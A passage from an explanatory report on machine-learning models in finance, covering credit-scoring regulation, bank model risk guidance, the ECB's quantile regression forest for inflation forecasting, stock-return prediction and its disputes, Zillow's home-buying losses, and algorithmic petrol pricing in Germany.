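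The US rules require a lender to give the main reasons for a refusal, while the European ruling requires the company to explain its procedure well enough for the person to understand how it used her data. A list of four factors that satisfies Regulation B may fall short in Europe. SCHUFA has since announced a new score based on 12 published criteria, which consumers can follow themselves. A company can also respond to such rules, then, by returning to something close to a scorecard.

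The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Developers of the high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check the quality of the data, document and test the system, and design it so that people can oversee it. Lenders will have to assess the system's effects on people's rights before using it, and then monitor it. The Act also gives people the right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them for credit scoring until 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

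### How banks control models they cannot explain

Bank supervisors worry about the depositor or taxpayer who suffers if a bank's models are wrong and the bank fails, rather than about the refused applicant. US banks long followed SR 11-7, a 2011 supervisory letter. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026, though many articles still describe it as current.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main controls. Experts who are independent enough to be objective should challenge a model throughout its life, and the bank should compare the model's predictions with actual outcomes. A bank that urgently needs a model before validation is complete should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The guidance also says that, for some models, examining the underlying theory may be less practical than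 measuring interpretability or comparing the model with others. It covers machine-learning credit models but excludes generative AI and AI agents, and regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew a booklet in its handbook and its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. Seven months earlier, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited the booklet's 2021 edition as requiring banks to decide whether a hard-to-evaluate model is explainable enough for its use.

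This brings US policy closer to London's view, but the new guidance does not require the tests he relies on. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, though they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that supervisors elsewhere should also accept some loss of explainability in exchange for better performance. A strict reading of existing rules could keep deep neural networks out of important decisions. The rules also require the most scrutiny for the riskiest models, and a model can count as risky because it is hard to explain, so the models that are hardest to explain must be explained most thoroughly. If a complex model helps a bank measure risk better, banning it could make the bank less safe.

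Under their proposal, the bank would have to justify choosing the complex model over a simpler one, for instance by comparing the two in a variety of scenarios. The complex model would have to be unambiguously and significantly better, and fall only a little short of the standard for explanations. The bank would then have to test repeatedly whether the outputs stay consistent, monitor them, and install circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme conditions. For the most important uses, it would have to be ready to stop using the model quickly, which in practice means keeping a simpler model or a manual process in reserve.

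The authors are more cautious about models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses, because the bank profits if its model makes loans look safe. They suggest allowing complex models only for some kinds of loan, or setting a stricter output floor. A floor limits how far the bank's own model can reduce the requirement, which limits the damage from a bad model even if nobody has found the fault. Under the Basel III international standards, a bank's risk-weighted assets must total at least 72.5 percent of the figure from the standard method. If the standard method gives $100 billion, the bank must use at least $72.5 billion, even if its own model gives a lower figure.

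The case for trading some explainability for accuracy is strong when a model affects only the bank's own risk. It is weaker when the model is used to refuse credit, because US lenders would still have to give reasons even if a bank supervisor relaxed its rules on explainability. The argument also assumes that the complex model is more accurate, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that, according to Canada's bank supervisor and the Global Risk Institute, complex models do not always predict more accurately than interpretable ones.

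Bankers seem willing to give up explainability for better performance, but many banks lack safeguards. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that 63 percent of 300 banking leaders surveyed in 31 countries would use a black-box model if it performed better than an explainable one. Only 19 percent of banks monitored their models for drift in real time, and 42 percent had no defined way to switch off a model that crossed preset limits. The software companies SAS and Microsoft, both partners in the research, have an interest in selling AI tools to banks.

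### What firms understand of their own models

In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 46 percent of firms that used AI or planned to reported only a partial understanding of their AI, and 34 percent reported a complete one. The 118 firms assessed themselves and may have meant very different things by "partial". Their understanding was partial mainly because they had bought models from other companies, so secrecy may matter as much as complexity. Although 81 percent of the firms using AI applied some method of explanation, many evidently still lacked a complete understanding.

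Supervisors disagree about what a bank should do with a model it has bought but does not fully understand. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a model unfit for use if the bank that bought it does not fully understand it. Japan's regulator lets banks validate such a model using the best information available. The Japanese rule is easier for banks to follow, but it gives sellers less reason to disclose information about their models.

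The new edition of the Bank of England's survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published in October, found that 86 percent of the 196 responding firms used AI, up from 75 percent in 2024. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the respondents and the scope of the questions had changed, and that most of the detailed findings come from 105 firms. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), other companies now supply 39 percent of firms' AI systems and 53 percent of those that firms rate as most important. Bought models were the main reason firms only partly understood their AI in 2024, so the growth in bought models makes it unlikely that understanding has improved much.

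The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that several participants from banks and insurers considered the traditional emphasis on a model's inner workings untenable for increasingly complex AI, and wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. The FCA has moved some way towards this view. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the regulator accepts that firms may be unable to explain complex systems in technical detail, but wants customers to know what part AI plays and what they can do if something goes wrong. The FCA also expects firms to stress-test their systems and keep fallback options, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

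A bank that buys a model needs the seller's cooperation for much of this testing. Lewis Silkin finds that firms negotiating AI contracts are paying more attention to audit rights, information about training data and notice of changes to the model. Without such rights, a lender could keep giving refused applicants reasons that describe the old credit model after the seller has updated it.

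## Machine-learning forecasts at central banks

Central banks supervise lenders that use opaque models, and at least one now relies on such a model in its own work. The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the euro area. A change in rates takes a long time to affect prices, so the bank needs to forecast inflation and estimate how far it might depart from the forecast. Since the end of 2022, the bank has used a machine-learning model called a quantile regression forest to help with both.

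### From past months to a forecast

The forest consists of decision trees like those in Epic's second sepsis model. Each tree uses tests, such as whether wages were growing faster than 3 percent, to sort past months into final groups called leaves. To make a forecast, the computer runs today's figures through the same tests, finds the leaf they land in, and looks up the inflation that followed the past months in that leaf.

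A single tree fits past data too closely to forecast well, so a forest combines many different trees. The ECB's forest has 500 (Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes, *Density forecasts of inflation*). The computer grows each tree on a random resample of the past months, in which some months appear several times and others not at all. At each split it considers only a random third of the variables, and every leaf must contain at least ten observations.

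An ordinary random forest keeps only the average outcome in each leaf. Meinshausen (2006), in *Quantile Regression Forests*, proposed keeping all the outcomes, which give a whole range of possible results instead of one number. Each past period i gets a weight that depends on how often it shares a leaf with the present:

wᵢ = (1/k) × Σₜ (1/nₜ if period i is in the same leaf as the present in tree t, otherwise 0)

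Here k is the number of trees and nₜ is the number of past periods in the leaf where the present lands in tree t. The estimated chance that inflation will be y or lower is the total weight of the past periods after which it was y or lower:

F(y) = Σ wᵢ, summed over the periods with yᵢ ≤ y

where yᵢ is the inflation that followed period i.

Suppose there are only four past quarters and four trees. In the first tree, the current quarter shares a leaf with quarters B and C, so each of those two gets a weight of one half. The other trees assign weights the same way, and the last column shows each past quarter's average weight across the four trees.

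| Past quarter | Inflation that followed | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Tree 4 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0.125 |
| B | 2% | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0.25 |
| C | 3% | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 6% | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |

The median forecast is 3 percent, and the chance of inflation above 2 percent is 0.5 + 0.125, or 62.5 percent. If the bank's staff had projected 2 percent, the forest's forecast would imply that inflation is more likely to exceed their figure than to fall below it.

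An economist can get some help from listing the past months with the most weight, but can't follow 500 trees to find out why the present resembles those months. The economist can see from the formula, however, that the median forecast can never exceed the highest inflation in the records, because the forecast consists of past outcomes. In the example, the limit is 6 percent.

### Use at the European Central Bank

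The ECB uses the forest to help produce its short-term inflation forecasts and to assess the risks around its staff's projections, according to a post on the bank's blog, *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026). The inputs are 60 variables that its inflation experts already monitor, covering expected inflation, costs, economic activity and financial conditions. The bank's older models for this kind of risk assessment typically use only a handful. The staff make projections once a quarter, while the bank updates the forest's forecasts several times a quarter as new data arrive. Philip Lane, a member of the ECB's Executive Board, has shown the forest's results in speeches. The bank also recently began using the method to estimate current economic growth.

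To look for risks, the staff compare their projection with the band between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the forest's forecast. If the forest is well calibrated, inflation should fall inside this band about two-thirds of the time. A projection near or below the bottom of the band signals a risk that inflation will be higher than the staff expect.

The post gives results for core inflation, which excludes energy and food, in 2025. For the second and fourth quarters, the band was mostly or entirely above the staff's projections, and inflation turned out 0.2 percentage points higher than projected. The projections were more accurate when they were near the middle of the band.

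This evidence is encouraging but weak. Someone tossing a coin would guess the direction of both misses correctly one time in four. Four quarters are also too few to check whether the band is the right width. Lenza and Paredes, two of the post's four authors, also developed the model. Finally, a correct warning of a 0.2-point miss does not show that the warning helped the bank set interest rates better.

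### Twenty years of test forecasts

Lenza and colleagues had tested the forest over a longer period before the bank's post appeared. They produced forecasts for each quarter from 2002 to 2022, each time fitting the model only to data from earlier months. This table compares the forest's errors with those of the staff's projections and of a forecast that inflation will stay unchanged. The figures are root mean squared errors in percentage points, which give extra weight to large misses.

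| Forecast | Forest | Staff | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prices, 3 months ahead | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| All prices, 6 months ahead | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| All prices, 12 months ahead | 1.97 | 1.65 | 1.87 |
| Core, 3 months ahead | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Core, 6 months ahead | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Core, 12 months ahead | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Up to six months ahead, the forest forecast core inflation about as well as the staff did, even though it had no information about planned tax changes or wars. At a year ahead, it did worse than assuming no change. This is a serious weakness for setting interest rates, because rates take a long time to affect inflation, and a good reason to use the forest only for short-term forecasts. The forest also had a slight advantage in the test because it used revised data, while the staff had only the first estimates.

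The researchers also compared the forest with a combination of 500 linear models, in which a given rise in wages always changes the inflation forecast by the same amount. In the forest, the effect can depend on the other variables. The two were about equally accurate over the whole period. The linear models did better on overall inflation around the financial crisis of 2007–2009, and the forest did better in the years of low inflation before the pandemic. Lenza and colleagues conclude that the forest should complement the bank's existing models rather than replace them.

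### What made the forest acceptable

*Quantile Regression Forests in Central Banking* (2025), a set of slides by the model's developers, lists several of economists' reasons for distrusting such a model, including that machine learning ignores what they know, explains nothing and predicts without identifying causes. The developers had answers to some of these. They chose inputs based on the Phillips curve and related theories of inflation. They calculate how much each input contributes to a forecast with Shapley values, the method many lenders use to find reasons for refusing a loan. They also found that the model's forecasts stay close to the staff's.

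The share of a forecast attributed to each input is easy to mistake for that input's causal effect. The input with the largest average influence is Euribor, the rate at which banks lend to one another. A higher rate goes with a higher inflation forecast because central banks raise rates when they expect inflation. If the ECB treated the shares as causal effects, it would cut rates to fight inflation, and the past relation between rates and inflation would break down, as Lucas warned. Commodity prices, by contrast, get almost no share of the forecast rise in inflation between 2019 and 2022, although higher energy prices were a main cause of the actual rise. The developers suggest that measures of expected inflation already captured the information in commodity prices.

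In *Forecasting euro area inflation with machine learning models* (2023), the model's developers state that the shares assigned to the inputs are not meant to capture causes. The 2026 post is less careful and credits the model with "explanations of how key variables of interest, such as inflation or output, evolve". The published method also divides only the median forecast among the inputs, while the bank uses the forest partly to warn of outcomes far from the median. *Mixing it up* (Schröder, 2025) proposes a way to divide the whole forecast range among the inputs and illustrates it with US inflation.

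The forest's closeness to the staff's projections, which the 2023 article calls a "striking similarity", is less informative than it looks, because both forecast the change in prices over twelve months, and half of those months have already passed when a forecast is made six months ahead. The developers therefore also measured how far the forest and the staff each departed from the linear models. The two departures had a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4, and the developers infer that the staff's judgement captures some of the same non-linear patterns as the forest. But they measured both departures from the same linear forecast, so any error peculiar to that forecast moves both in the same direction. If the three forecasts differed only by independent errors of equal size, the correlation would be 0.5, so a correlation of 0.4 is poor evidence that the forest and the staff's judgement capture the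 same patterns.

Even real agreement with experts is evidence of accuracy only when the experts are accurate. Candelon and Roccazzella (2025), in *Evaluating Inflation Forecasts in the Euro Area*, found that the ECB was the most informative forecaster of euro area inflation from 2009 to 2021 but lost that position in 2022, the year it adopted the forest. A second forecast that always matched the staff's would also never warn them of a mistake. The forest's warnings in 2025 were useful because its forecasts differed from theirs. Familiar results probably helped the forest gain acceptance, since economists would have been slow to trust a new model that contradicted them every quarter, but such results should count for much less than the record of errors.

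### The inflation surge

From 2021, inflation in the euro area rose further than at any time in the forest's data, and both the forest and the linear models had difficulty forecasting it. The most detailed study of this period is the 2024 version of *Density forecasts of inflation*, in which the forest's developers tried a version of it on French data and compared it with the forecasts of INSEE, France's national statistics institute. The paper reports that the forest responded later than INSEE's staff to the jump in prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, and then missed the broad fall in inflation that began in May 2023.

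The forest's errors one month ahead were about seven times as large as those of INSEE's staff (1.67 against 0.24). The comparison favours the staff, who made their estimates in the middle of the month being forecast, when early figures for energy and food prices were already available. But the forest's lateness is to be expected, because it can only reuse past outcomes. When nearly all of those come from calm years, even the trees that isolate unusual conditions have few high outcomes to draw on.

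The French test also shows that a sensible explanation can accompany inaccurate forecasts. When the developers divided the forest's forecasts among the inputs, they found that the main influences were commodity prices, financial variables and economic activity, which matched the view of INSEE's own forecasters. Over the same months, the forecasts were often far from actual inflation, so an economist who judged the forest by this explanation would have trusted it while it was performing poorly.

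Zittrain's prediction that opaque models fail when conditions change fits this episode fairly well, except that the linear models also did poorly and anyone could see the errors within weeks, because inflation figures come out every month. The ECB's forest now has data from the surge and should forecast a similar one better. That may soon be tested, since Newsquawk's *ECB's Lane says that inflation risks being above 2% for some time* reports that Lane expects higher energy prices to keep inflation well above target into the first half of 2027.

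### A simpler method in the Netherlands

Economists at the Dutch central bank compared about 60 versions of forecasting models on Dutch inflation from 2010 to 2023, during which inflation peaked at 17.1 percent (Berben, Rasiawan and de Winter, 2025, *Forecasting Dutch inflation using machine learning methods*). Ridge regression was the most accurate overall, while forests and other tree models did relatively poorly. A ridge regression forecast is a weighted sum of the inputs, with a penalty on large weights when the model is fitted. Anyone who has the weights can work out the forecast by hand, though this would be slow with more than 500 possible inputs.

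How the economists set up the task mattered at least as much as which model they chose. Ridge regression did best when they forecast each coming month's change in prices and added the changes up, but it was the worst of the machine-learning methods when they forecast the yearly rate in one step. A bank that tried only the one-step approach might have concluded that it needed a more complex model.

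The Dutch central bank's official forecasts were harder to beat than the simple benchmarks. Hardly any model improved on them for overall, core or services inflation, and many did significantly worse. Berben and colleagues suggest this is because the bank's forecasters take account of announced tax changes, which are not in the models' data. The exception was inflation in industrial goods other than energy, where a random forest and a set of boosted trees each beat the official forecast at some horizons.

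These results weaken the case for an opaque model of inflation, but they come from one small country. In India, by contrast, tree models made much smaller errors than linear ones on quarterly data from 2000 to 2023, according to *Non-linear Phillips Curve for India* (Pratap, Pawar and Sengupta, 2025). They also beat neural networks, which need more data. The results may differ between the two countries because Indian inflation moved between high and low levels several times in those years, which gave the trees examples of both. Pratap and Pawar work at the Reserve Bank of India, but the paper is their own research and does not describe how the bank makes its forecasts.

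A shortage of examples affects all this work. Epic could fit its sepsis model to hundreds of thousands of patient encounters, while the ECB's developers had about 370 months of data, with only one large surge in prices. With so little data, a complex model has few chances to learn patterns that a simple one would miss.

### Crisis prediction and Shapley regressions

Financial crises are rare, so Kristina Bluwstein and colleagues at the Bank of England used records from 17 countries between 1870 and 2016 to predict them. In their 2020 paper, most of the machine-learning models they tried did better than logistic regression. The most important inputs were the growth of credit and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. A small or negative gap raised the predicted risk most when interest rates were low and credit was growing fast, a combination that a plain weighted sum would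 miss. Economists had long suspected that both inputs mattered, which makes the result easier to believe. But many of the crises happened under banking and currency systems that no longer exist. Also, if regulators act on a warning and prevent a crisis, the warning will look like a false alarm.

The Bank of England's economists also worked on a weakness of Shapley values, which show how much a model relied on an input but not whether it was right to. Andreas Joseph's answer, the Shapley regression, compares the shares with what actually happened:

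yₜ = α + Σⱼ βⱼφⱼₜ + error

Here yₜ is the outcome in period t and φⱼₜ is the Shapley value of input j in the model's forecast for that period. If inflation tends to be one point higher when wages raise the model's inflation forecast by one point, other things equal, β for wages is about 1 and the model gave wages the right influence. If β is indistinguishable from zero, there is no good evidence that using wages improved the forecasts.

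Pratap and colleagues applied this test to their forest for India and found that the main influences were expected inflation, past inflation, unusual rainfall and the output gap (how far the economy is from its normal capacity). This is better evidence than a list of plausible reasons, because an input that adds nothing can fail the test. But like the Shapley values, the test does not identify causes.

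## Models that trade assets, value houses and set prices

Investors, home-buying companies and retailers use models to act in the same markets that the models predict, whereas a central bank's inflation forecast has little direct effect on shop prices. If a fund buys a share because its model predicts a rise, the purchase pushes the price up and leaves less to gain. A company that bids for houses gets only those whose owners accept its bid. Lucas's objection to economic policy models therefore applies to private firms as well. An out-of-sample test on old data can't reveal the problem, because the model was not yet trading, bidding or setting prices when those data were recorded.

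### Predicting share returns

*Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2018), the best-known comparison of machine-learning methods for this task, used data on nearly 30,000 US stocks from 1957 to 2016. The models used 920 inputs to predict each stock's return over the next month, minus the interest on Treasury bills. The inputs were 94 characteristics of each stock, such as the company's size and recent price changes; the same characteristics combined with eight measures of the economy; and the company's industry. The researchers fitted the models on the first 18 years, used the next 12 to choose settings such as the size of the penalty, and tested them on 1987 to 2016, refitting once a year.

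They measured accuracy with an out-of-sample R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(r − r̂)² / Σr²

Here r is a stock's actual return in a month and r̂ is the forecast. Perfect forecasts would score 100 percent, and always forecasting zero would score 0. The researchers also simulated a portfolio that each month bought the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and bet against the tenth with the lowest. They judged it by its Sharpe ratio, the average return above the safe interest rate divided by the volatility of returns.

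| Method | Monthly R² | Yearly Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, 920 inputs | −3.46% | – |
| Ordinary regression, 3 inputs | 0.16% | 0.61 |
| Penalised regression | 0.11% | 0.39 |
| Random forest | 0.33% | 0.98 |
| Boosted trees | 0.34% | 0.81 |
| Neural network, 3 layers | 0.40% | 1.20 |
| Neural network, 4 layers | 0.39% | 1.35 |

The portfolios in the table invest more in larger companies. An investor in 1987 could not have known that the four-layer network would do best. When the researchers chose a method each year using only earlier data, the Sharpe ratio was 1.23, still about twice that of the three-input regression.

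An R² of 0.4 percent leaves 99.6 percent of the variation in returns unexplained, so a forecast for any one stock is nearly useless. It can still be worth money, because an investor can spread bets over hundreds of stocks and much of the noise cancels out. Even for a single asset, a small R² matters more than it seems to. If an investor who simply holds the asset gets a Sharpe ratio of SR, one who uses the forecasts well can get

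SR\* = √[(SR² + R²) / (1 − R²)]

The S&P 500 index had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.51 in the test period, or about 0.147 a month. The monthly figure squared is 0.022. The three-layer network's forecasts for the index, built up from its forecasts for individual stocks, had a monthly R² of 1.8 percent, or 0.018, and adding this to the squared Sharpe ratio nearly doubles the top of the fraction. The resulting Sharpe ratio is about 0.20 a month, or 0.70 a year. In a simulation with limits on borrowing, the investor's yearly ratio was slightly higher, at 0.77.

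These returns exclude trading costs, and the network portfolios traded more than their whole value every month. The four-layer network's portfolio earned 2.3 percent a month with turnover of 127 percent. If each trade cost 0.2 percent of its value, costs would reduce the monthly return by about a quarter of a percentage point. If each trade cost 1 percent, which is possible for shares in very small companies, costs would consume more than half the return.

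Avramov, Cheng and Metzker, in *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions*, found that deep learning strategies made much of their profit from stocks that are hard to trade. Profits shrank considerably when the researchers excluded the smallest companies, companies in financial distress, or periods of high volatility, and reasonable trading costs reduced them further. In Gu and colleagues' own results, the four-layer network's Sharpe ratio, with equal amounts invested in every stock, also fell from 2.45 to 1.69 when the smallest companies were excluded.

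The networks had a higher R² for the 1,000 largest stocks than for the 1,000 smallest (0.70 against 0.45 percent with three layers), but a model can predict large stocks more accurately and still find more profit in small ones. This is because R² is a share of the variation in returns, and small stocks vary more. If returns typically vary by 8 percent a month for large stocks and 20 percent for small ones, these figures correspond to predictable differences of about 0.7 and 1.3 percentage points.

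### Why published patterns fade

All the models relied mainly on the same kinds of input, especially recent price changes, how easily investors can trade the stock, and volatility. Gu and colleagues state that this does not identify an economic mechanism. The mechanism matters to investors because it affects how long the profits will last. If some stocks earn more because they are riskier, investors will go on demanding the extra return. But if they earn more because other investors make a mistake, people who notice it will trade on it until little of the profit is left.

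McLean and Pontiff (2016) studied 97 variables that academic papers had claimed could predict returns. Returns from trading on them were 26 percent lower than in the original study after its data ended but before its publication, and 58 percent lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26 percent as an upper limit on how much of the original results was due to luck. They estimate that the remaining 32 percentage points came from investors learning about the patterns from the papers.

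The results for 1987 to 2016 are harder to interpret because researchers published many of the 94 characteristics during those years or later. A fund in 1987 would not have known to use them, and a fund that uses them today competes with everyone else who has read the papers. The test withheld future returns from the models, but the researchers still used inputs that later studies had already found to work.

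Funds that trade real money have done less well than the simulations. Chen and Ren (2022) studied a small group of US mutual funds that use AI to pick stocks. The funds did not beat the market, but they did better than similar funds run by people, partly because of lower trading costs. AIEQ, a fund launched in 2017 that used IBM's Watson software, trailed the S&P 500 over its first five years. But firms with a very profitable model have little reason to sell it to the public, so public funds may not represent the best models.

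The most successful private example is Medallion, a fund run by the US company Renaissance Technologies. Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) reports that it earned an average of 66 percent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. By 1997, the firm's staff could not fully understand more than half of the trading signals they were finding, but they used such signals if the statistical evidence was strong enough. Medallion's record is good evidence that an opaque model can work for decades in a market where mistakes lose money, but poor evidence about a typical fund, because people know about Medallion as a result of its success.

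Renaissance also limited Medallion's size, because any fund's large purchases push up the price it pays. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a share will rise by 2 percent, and every $1 million the fund spends raises the price it pays by 0.1 percent. Spending $10 million leaves a gain of 1 percent, or $100,000. Spending $20 million leaves no gain, although the forecast was just as accurate.

### The dispute over complexity

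Gu and colleagues found that networks with more than three layers did no better than shallower ones, probably because there is little data and returns are noisy. By contrast, Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2024) argue in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* that simple models severely understate how predictable the returns of the whole US stock market are, and that models with more parameters than observations do better.

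In their most striking test, a model with 12,000 inputs learned from only 12 months of data at a time. The researchers started with 15 real inputs, including dividend yields, interest rates and the previous month's return. They then turned these into thousands of others by mixing them at random:

sin(γω′x) and cos(γω′x)

where x is the list of 15 inputs, ω′x is their sum with random weights ω, and γ is a fixed number, here 2. With 12,000 inputs and 12 observations, countless sets of weights fit the past perfectly. The method picks the set whose squares have the smallest sum. The resulting forecasts told an investor how much to hold in the market each month, and the strategy made money on data the model had not seen. An earlier version of *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* credited this largely to the model's "remarkable ability to predict recessions".

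The economist Stefan Nagel doubts that the model learned anything from its 12 months. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, shows that its forecast is always a weighted average of the 12 returns in the window. The weight on each month depends on how similar its inputs were to today's. With thousands of random inputs, the similarity comes very close to

k = exp(−½γ²d²)

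where d is the distance between the 15 real inputs then and now. Dividend yields and interest rates change slowly, so last month usually resembles the present more than last year does. This example uses made-up distances, which double when the inputs are more volatile.

| | 1 month ago | 6 months ago | 12 months ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, calm period | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Similarity, calm period | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
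| Distance, volatile period | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Similarity, volatile period | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

The model also adjusts for how similar the past months are to one another, but on average older months still get less weight. It therefore tends to buy after recent rises, a momentum strategy, and to hold less when its inputs are volatile. It would do this whether or not momentum had been profitable. Volatility often increases before and during recessions, which would explain why the model seemed to predict them.

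To test this explanation, Nagel tried a simple rule that gives steadily smaller weights to older returns and divides the total by the recent volatility of the inputs. The rule did slightly better than the model with 12,000 inputs. After he allowed for the rule's returns, the complex model's extra return fell by about two thirds, and what remained could easily be due to chance. He then altered the historical returns so that rises tended to be followed by falls. A model that learned from its data should have stopped buying after rises, but this one kept doing so and lost money.

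Malamud and Kelly (2025), who support the original strategy, respond in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* that the recent challenges have little bearing on their theory or empirical findings. They distinguish a model's nominal complexity, the number of its parameters, from its effective complexity. In a separate criticism, Daniel Buncic found that performance stopped rising with complexity if he averaged the forecasts from many random draws before measuring performance. Malamud and Kelly reply, according to Nagel, that an average of many simple models is itself a complex model.

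That is a reasonable answer to Buncic, and Nagel's result does not refute the general theory that complex models can predict better. Nagel accepts that, with a much longer window, the same method could search decades of returns for months like the present and learn something from what followed them. But the test on altered returns is strong evidence that the 12-month version did not learn momentum from the data.

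More recent papers disagree about whether longer windows or heavier penalties help. In *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried windows of 12, 60 and 120 months, and the complex models never beat a forecast equal to the average past return. A model with 1,000 inputs and a very heavy penalty effectively has one parameter, because the penalty shrinks every weight almost to zero. Guo, Huang and colleagues conclude that the usual inputs have no real power to predict the market, and that the strategy's early success ended after 1975.

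Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, finds that such models can be useful if the penalty is large enough, and derives the minimum penalty, which is higher when the relation between inputs and returns is weak or changes over time. His portfolios did better than a simple strategy of betting against recent price moves. Guo and colleagues used the past average as their benchmark instead, so both results could be correct. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) uses the performance of such models to estimate a lower bound on how predictable the market really is.

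An investor can use Nagel's explanation to tell when the strategy would fail. Decades of out-of-sample results could not show this, because momentum happened to be profitable for much of that time. This supports Zittrain's view that knowing why something works gives early warning, although finding the reason took an economist with the full code and data.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow, a US property website, began buying houses in 2018 through Zillow Offers. An owner who wanted a quick sale entered the address and answered questions about the house. Zillow's models estimated the house's value and forecast what it would sell for a few months later. The company subtracted its fee and the costs of repairing, holding and reselling the house, then confirmed the offer after an inspection. In early 2021 it also began using the Zestimate, the automatic valuation on its website, as the initial offer for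 some homes. For homes not on the market, half of Zestimates differed from the eventual sale price by more than about 7 percent.

Such errors do not cancel out when owners can choose whether to sell. Suppose 900 people each own a house they know is worth $300,000, and none will sell for less. The model values 300 of the houses at $282,000, 300 at $300,000 and 300 at $318,000. Its average error is zero, but a company that bids the model's values loses money, because the owners of the undervalued houses refuse to sell and the company overpays by $18,000 for each overvalued one.

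| Company's bid | Houses bought | Average price paid | Total overpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18,000 below the estimate | 300 | $300,000 | $0 |
| Equal to the estimate | 600 | $309,000 | $5.4 million |
| $18,000 above the estimate | 900 | $318,000 | $16.2 million |

Owners refuse offers that undervalue their houses, so the company buys too few of the houses it has undervalued and all of those it has overvalued. In practice, owners often accept somewhat less in return for a quick and certain sale, and this discount makes the business possible. Competition reduces this discount, because an owner with several offers will take the highest, which is likely to come from the company that has overvalued the house the most. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020) found that these companies mostly bought homes that were easy to value and resell, which limits the problem but also how fast they can grow.

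In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. In November it announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million, or about $31,000 for each home bought in the third quarter, because it had bought homes that quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. The business lost $881 million in 2021.

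Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. The forecasts were part of the problem. In the spring Zillow had sold houses for more than it expected, and by the autumn it was selling them for less than it expected. Like the ECB's forest, Zillow's models had few past examples of prices rising so fast, or of how such a rise ends.

US house prices overall were still rising, but more slowly. If a model expected prices to keep rising by 1.5 percent a month and they rose by only 0.75 percent, its forecast for four months ahead would be about 3 percent too high. The write-down was roughly 8 percent of the average price of the homes Zillow sold that quarter, so on these rough figures the slowdown explains less than half of it. Opendoor, a larger rival that bought houses in the same months, kept reselling them at a profit before overheads. Prices later fell,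 which was a greater danger, and Opendoor lost about $1.4 billion in 2022.

Managers' decisions probably explain much of the rest. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2021 that Zillow bought too few houses early that year because its bids were too low for the rising market. To catch up with Opendoor, managers started Project Ketchup, under which they raised offers above what the company's models and analysts had proposed. Staff who checked the prices were reportedly discouraged from questioning them. Shareholders who sued the company make similar allegations.

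If this account is right, Zillow moved down the table above just as its models were starting to overestimate future prices. A better model would have reduced the losses, but management had chosen to pay above the model's recommended prices. An explanation of each valuation might have helped an analyst find a particular mistake, such as an unrecorded problem with a house. Zillow could spot trouble in the business without an explanation of the model by looking at the homes it had bought, rather than all those it had valued, and comparing their purchase and sale prices. But those sales came months after the purchases, and Zillow was buying three houses for every one it sold.

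### Petrol prices in Germany

Unlike Zillow's model, pricing software can work well for the companies that use it while making their customers worse off. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where such software became widely available in 2017. German stations must report every price change to the competition authority, so the researchers had detailed price records, but they had no record of which stations used the software.

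The researchers inferred which stations had adopted pricing software from their prices. Software can change prices more often than a person can, in smaller steps, and can respond faster to a competitor. The researchers looked for sudden, lasting changes in measures of this behavior at each station, and counted a station as an adopter if several measures changed at around the same time. In an early version of the study, about 30 percent of stations counted as adopters, and most of the changes came in mid-2017. That timing makes the method more believable, though it will still have misclassified some stations.

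Petrol stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, for instance because their local market is changing. The researchers therefore used adoption across a station's whole brand to predict whether that station would adopt, since a decision at the brand's headquarters is less likely to depend on conditions around one station. This is a standard way to separate the effect of the software from the reasons for adopting it, but it fails if headquarters adopted for reasons that also affected margins in other ways.

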